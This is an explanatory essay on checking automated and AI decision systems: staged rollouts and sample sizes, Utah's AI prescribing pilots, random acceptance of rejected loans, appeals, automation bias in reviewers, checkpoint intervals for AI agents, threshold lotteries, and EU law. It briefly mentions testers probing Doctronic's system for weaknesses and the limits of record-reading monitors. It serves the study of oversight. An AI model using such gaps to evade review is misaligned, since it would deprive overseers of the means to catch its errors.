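In a staged release, a developer gives a system or an update to a small group first, then to larger groups, checking the results before each expansion. This limits concentrated error. If an update makes 1% of decisions wrong, releasing it to 1,000 people first causes about ten errors, while releasing it to a million at once causes about 10,000.

Each step has to include enough cases for a fault to appear. If a fault affects a share p of cases independently, the chance that n cases contain no example of it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

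n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), or roughly 3/p

It takes about 3,000 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one instance of a fault that affects one case in 1,000. Drug safety researchers call this the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that if none of n patients has a particular side effect, its true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/n. Measuring how common a fault is takes many more cases. *Safety and Effectiveness of Motherwort Injection for Hemostasis and Menstrual Regulation*, a plan for a drug study, calculates that 3,800 patients would probably be enough to see one reaction that affects 0.079% of people. The researchers decided to recruit 20,000, who should produce about 16 such reactions.

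Utah is trying staged release with medical AI. In October 2026 the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI prescribes acne creams to adults without a doctor's visit. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of oversight. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it goes out. The AI then prescribes alone, and a physician reviews its decisions afterwards until the 500th patient. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

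| Patients so far | Chance that a 1-in-1,000 fault has appeared | Highest plausible fault rate if none has appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 3% |
| 500 | 39% | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 0.1% |

When the weekly samples begin, a fault that affects one patient in 1,000 will probably not have occurred yet. That may be acceptable for acne creams. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the AI can choose only from preapproved treatments, and the pilot excludes severe acne and oral medicines. The same stages would be much too short for a drug that can kill. Nolla also has a financial reason to look for faults itself, because the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars the company from disclaiming liability for harm from the AI's decisions.

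Checking a sample afterwards finds faults slowly. In an earlier Utah pilot, an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* reports that doctors will eventually check about 10% of its renewals at random. At that rate, for each faulty renewal in the sample, about nine other faulty renewals will reach patients unchecked, however rare the fault is.

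Doctronic's first results come from the stage when doctors still review everything. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the rest to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory test, for the others. A second doctor often disagreed that this information was needed. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, at least one of the two doctors found the recommended renewal appropriate 97% of the time. So in about two of every 100 requests, the AI would have renewed a prescription that neither doctor was ready to approve.

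The main drawback of staged release is delay. In November 2026, ten months after the launch, a doctor still had to authorise every Doctronic renewal (Tanner, 2026, *States split on regulating AI in medicine*), so the pilot could do little for patients who struggle to see a doctor. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had heard of no serious safety incidents, but it had no robust evidence of benefits because it had planned to measure most of them in later stages. The state's Medical Licensing Board thought even this pace was too fast. In April it asked for the pilot to be suspended, arguing that each renewal needs a clinical reassessment.

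A trial cannot reveal a fault if it lacks the conditions that cause it, however many cases it includes. For example, some acne creams are unsuitable during pregnancy. If an AI failed to ask about pregnancy, even a trial with 100,000 patients would not reveal this if none of them were pregnant. Twenty invented pregnant patients would expose the fault in an afternoon, if somebody thought to test for it. Testers who deliberately tried to misuse Doctronic's system found potential weaknesses that ordinary patients would be unlikely to trigger.

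Past cases also become weaker evidence whenever the developer changes the system, because three thousand cases without a fault are good evidence only about the version that handled them. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy, warned that vendors may significantly change a tool after its adoption without facing the same scrutiny again.

### Learning from rejected cases

A bank finds out whether someone repays a loan only if it makes the loan. The lending models that Caetano and colleagues describe are trained on whether past customers repaid, so the training data has no outcomes for applicants the bank rejected. If a model is wrong about a group that the bank always rejects, retraining it on the bank's new records will not correct the mistake.

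Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, prove a general version of this point. If a right decision and a wrong one leave identical records, no monitor that reads only those records can tell them apart. Robodebt had the same problem. Their example is a citation of a nonexistent paper, which looks the same as a real citation until somebody searches for the paper.

The remedy is to accept a random sample of the rejected cases and see what happens. Suppose a bank earns £200 on each loan that a customer repays and loses £1,800 on each default. It breaks even if 90% repay, so it rejects anyone whose estimated chance of repaying is lower. Each year 1,000 recent immigrants apply. Because their credit histories are short, the bank's model estimates that 80% would repay, and the bank rejects them all. In fact 95% would repay. The bank now lends to 100 of them, chosen at random.

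| | If the model is right (80% repay) | If the model is wrong (95% repay) |
|---|---|---|
| Bank's records without the trial | No loans | No loans |
| Expected defaults among 100 trial loans | 20 | 5 |
| Expected result of the trial | £20,000 loss | £10,000 profit |
| Best policy afterwards | Keep rejecting the group | Lend to all 1,000, for £100,000 a year |

The number of defaults would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 4 if the model is right and about 2 if it is wrong, so the trial would almost certainly show whether the model is right. The bank would risk £20,000 on the trial to find out whether it is missing out on £100,000 a year.

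A sample spread over everyone the bank rejects can miss the model's mistake about one group. If the bank rejects 4,000 people and lends to 100 of them, only about 25 will come from that group. Even if the model were right about them, there would be a 10% chance of two or fewer defaults, so a low number would be weak evidence that the model is wrong. The bank also has to choose applicants at random within each group. If loan officers pick those who seem most promising, the results will not apply to the others.

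The method can also harm borrowers, since those who default end up with debts and a damaged credit record. In other fields it would be reckless. A hospital, for example, should not give random patients a drug that its software has judged dangerous for them. In such fields, an organisation can instead give a random sample of rejected cases a better test without accepting them. An employer can interview some low scorers, although an interview is weaker evidence than a year at work. A welfare agency can check random claims that its fraud model did not flag, which would also reveal people who receive too little. Utah gets similar information from Doctronic because a doctor sees every request that the AI declines to approve. The doctors considered 31% of those referrals overcautious, which a count of harmful renewals would not have shown.

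### Why appeals find so few of the errors

An appeal brings in facts from the person most likely to have them. A parent could tell HMRC that the family never boarded its flight, and a Robodebt recipient with payslips could prove when they had earned their income. With appeals, the organisation also has to collect extra facts only where somebody thinks it has made a mistake.

People can appeal only if they learn of the decision, suspect it is wrong and can find evidence. Robodebt letters often went to old addresses and did not explain the calculation. A rejected job applicant may never learn that an algorithm scored them. Small losses are often not worth contesting. Someone who faces a wrongful charge of £120 and sees a 30% chance of winning can expect to gain £36, which may not cover the wages lost by taking a morning off work. Even when Australia offered compensation for Robodebt, most people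 with unlawful debts did not register for it.

An organisation that judges a system by its successful appeals will think it more accurate than it is. If 1,000 of 100,000 decisions are wrong, a tenth of the people affected by those errors appeal and 80% of them win, the appeals will reveal only 80 errors, an apparent error rate of 0.08% instead of 1%. People with more time, education or legal help are probably more likely to appeal, so the count may also hide which groups the system treats worst. Rechecking a random sample of all decisions avoids both problems.

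Appeals are more useful when the organisation checks whether successful ones share a cause. If 80 people win for the same reason, it should recheck everyone else that reason could apply to. Australia's department instead corrected individual debts and kept the averaging rule.

Staff have to hear the appeals, and some people will exaggerate. The agency also has to decide whether to keep paying a benefit until the appeal ends. Continuing to pay gives people with no case a reason to appeal too, but stopping may leave people with a good case without money for months. Stopping seems the worse default for a benefit that pays for food, particularly when the agency can recover an overpayment later.

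### Reviewers who defer to the machine

Human review works only if reviewers are willing and able to disagree with the system. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated advice and discount evidence against it.

Training does not reliably prevent people from relying on flawed AI advice. In a trial described by NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI assessed six fictitious patients, with the option of consulting ChatGPT. Researchers had inserted serious errors into its advice for a randomly chosen half of the physicians. Physicians who got the flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, even though only about 70% consulted the chatbot.

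Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, found similar deference in hiring when 528 people chose among equally qualified candidates with advice from a simulated AI. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that people chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when the AI was neutral or absent, but followed a biased AI whichever group it favoured. TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* adds that they took the biased advice up to 90% of the time. Even people who rated the AI as poor shifted their choices by nearly 50 percentage points in some severe-bias conditions.

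*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an older study that measured how much experience helps. In it, 27 radiologists rated mammograms shown alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

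The study probably exaggerates the problem in practice. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and then 12 of the next 40 were wrong, a very high error rate for a medical product. Other evidence is more encouraging. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the task. When experts did something close to their real work, three studies found much weaker bias and four found none. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, 6.5% of an AI's responses contained clinically significant invented claims, but the cardiologists supervising it usually noticed them and made fewer errors overall with its help.

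How readily people defer to an AI seems to depend heavily on their job. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's mistake if doing so took extra effort. A cardiologist with one difficult patient has much more reason to make that effort than an official with a thousand files to approve by Friday.

Reviewers also make mistakes, and these matter more as the system improves. If reviewers correct half of a system's errors but wrongly overturn 2% of its correct decisions, they lower a 5% error rate to 4.4% (half of 5%, plus 2% of 95%). However, they raise a 1% error rate to about 2.5%. An organisation should therefore measure how often reviewers miss errors and how often they overturn correct decisions before it assumes that human review makes decisions safer. One way is to insert cases with known answers,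 as airports do when they add images of weapons to luggage scans.

Legal liability can encourage people to defer to AI. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes an experiment in which 652 adults judged a malpractice case against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. When no AI was involved, 56.3% sided with the patient, compared with 72.9% when an AI had flagged the bleed. A doctor who wrongly overrules an AI is therefore more likely to be held liable than one who makes the same mistake without using AI. Telling participants that half of the AI's flags were false alarms lowered the share siding with the patient to 48.8%. In a second experiment, about 75% sided against a radiologist who read the scan only after seeing the AI's flag, and 53% against one who had also read it beforehand. Reading the scan first takes longer,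 but it protects the doctor's independent judgement and legal position.

In November 2026 Utah's AI office published a draft law that defines what counts as meaningful review of clinical AI. A licensed professional would have to evaluate the specific output for the specific patient before it takes effect, and have the authority to change or reject it. The draft excludes five weaker arrangements:

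- reviewing some of the AI's decisions and not others
- reviewing a decision only once the patient has received it
- making sure that the software worked or the paperwork is in order, without judging the decision itself
- treating a clinician's silence as approval
- giving the clinician too many cases, too little time or too little information

By this standard, only the first stage of Nolla's pilot includes meaningful review, so the later stages could continue only under a special agreement with the state. Waymo's remote staff faced the overload described in the last item during the San Francisco blackout. Meeting the standard is expensive. At two minutes per case, reviewing a million decisions takes about 33,000 hours, or a year's work for some 20 people. Such review makes sense for a dangerous drug, but for an acne cream the delay and expense could easily outweigh the errors it prevents.

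An AI agent that carries out a long task also needs checks along the way, since an early mistake can spoil everything after it. Li and colleagues calculate how far apart the checks can be. If each step is correct with a probability of at least p, given that the earlier steps were correct, then L steps are all correct with a probability of at least pᴸ. To keep this above a target τ, the longest permissible stretch between checks is

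L = ln τ / ln p, rounded down

If each step is 95% reliable and the chance that every step is correct must stay above 50%, somebody has to check the work after 13 steps. With 99% reliability and a 90% target, somebody has to check after ten. There should also be an extra check before any step that can't be undone, such as making a payment or deleting a database.

### Drawing lots near the threshold

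Adding randomness to a system's decisions is meant to stop it from rejecting the same people everywhere. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman (2022) argue that an employer who rejects somebody for an arbitrary reason may do little harm, because other employers remain. But if one algorithm applies that reason across a whole field, the person is shut out of the field. Randomness spreads such rejections over more people.

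Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, add an argument that applies even to a single decision. They build on the philosopher John Broome's idea of a claim, something a person is owed as a matter of fairness. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, choosing either outright ignores the other's claim, whereas a lottery gives both a chance. Broome thinks it implausible that a patient with a slightly weaker claim should have no chance, so he favours a lottery in which stronger claims bring better odds.

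Uncertainty in the scores strengthens the case for a lottery between close candidates. Suppose Alice scores 71 on a test and Ben scores 70, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 5. With no other information, the chance that Alice is really the better candidate is about 56%. An employer who always hires Alice treats a near-tie as a clear result. If Ben had scored 56, the chance would be about 98%, and a lottery would be hard to defend.

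The main objection to lotteries is that chance is unfair to the better candidate. The philosopher Brad Hooker made this objection against Broome. In the version that Jain and colleagues discuss, one patient has a 99% chance of surviving with a kidney and another has a 1% chance. Even a weighted lottery would occasionally give the kidney to the second patient, and the first would probably die as a result. Jain and colleagues accept that this would be wrong, and suggest a partial lottery that leaves out very strong and very weak claims.

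Suppose five employers use the same ranking of 100 applicants, and each has 20 interviews to offer. Normally the top 20 get interviews everywhere and the other 80 get none. In a partial lottery, each employer interviews the top ten and draws lots for its other ten places among those ranked 11th to 30th. If the employers draw separately, the person ranked 25th has an even chance at each one, which raises their chance of at least one interview from zero to 97% (1 − 0.5⁵). The person ranked 15th gets an average of 2.5 interviews instead of five.

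The employers lose little if the ranking near the cutoff is unreliable. If 60% of those ranked 11th to 20th are suitable and 55% of those ranked 21st to 30th are, each employer interviews on average 0.25 fewer suitable people out of 20. But the draws have to be separate for each employer, because a vendor that made one draw and sent the result to all five would exclude the same ten people everywhere.

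Jain and colleagues tested the idea on Swiss records of 78,294 unemployed people, aiming to give limited help to those who would otherwise stay out of work for at least a year. When they chose the quarter with the highest predicted risk, 63.3% of the choices were correct, and drawing lots for half the places near the cutoff lowered this by only 0.8 percentage points. They also trained 11 versions of a model on different parts of the data, gave places to people every version selected, and drew lots among people the versions disagreed on. With one type of model, this put 32% of the places into the lottery and lowered the share of correct choices from 64.3% to 64.1%.

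In a separate simulation, a lottery that lowered each decision-maker's expected results by about 2% led to a reduction of more than 20% in the share of people whom everyone rejected, provided there were more than two decision-makers. These results come from records and simulations, so they don't show how applicants would react to losing a draw. Lotteries have already been used for school admissions and to allocate scarce COVID-19 treatments.

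Hooker's objection has little force for a single opportunity near the cutoff, because nobody can reliably tell which candidate is better. It has more force when a small difference in the score reflects years of work. A lottery also gives up one advantage of a central system, which is that two people with identical files get the same answer. Employers would need to record the draws so an auditor could check that nobody used "chance" to hide discrimination.

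The lottery can also serve as a sample of rejected cases, because it lets the employer see how well people just below the old cutoff perform, though not people far below it. A lottery suits only scarce goods. A court should not acquit defendants by lot, as Jain and colleagues point out, and a benefits agency should pay everyone who qualifies.

### What European law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone a loan or a job can have such an effect. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises it with suitable safeguards. In the first two cases, the organisation must at least let the person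 obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. This seemed to let a credit agency avoid the rule by producing a score and leaving the formal decision to a bank. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice closed much of this gap in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, an employer who nearly always follows a vendor's ranking may not escape Article 22 by having a recruiter give final approval.

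The EU's AI Act sets duties for high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. Providers must manage risks, test their systems, use suitable data and keep records of how the systems work. As Li and colleagues summarise it, Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee a system while it is in use, through measures that fit its risks, autonomy and context. Overseers must be able to override or stop the system. The article also explicitly mentions automation bias. For most systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

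*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes that both laws depend on human oversight. The evidence on deference suggests that a company could appoint a reviewer, mention automation bias in the training and still catch few errors. Neither law specifically requires companies to accept a random sample of rejected cases or to draw lots for cases near a threshold, although companies could use random acceptance to monitor a system's accuracy.

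The high-risk duties do not apply yet because an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as hiring and benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

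Even then, the AI Act would probably not cover a European version of Robodebt. Its definition of AI excludes programs that only follow rules written entirely by people, and Robodebt's computer divided annual income using a fixed rule. But Article 22 of the GDPR covers any fully automated decision that uses personal data, however simple the calculation.
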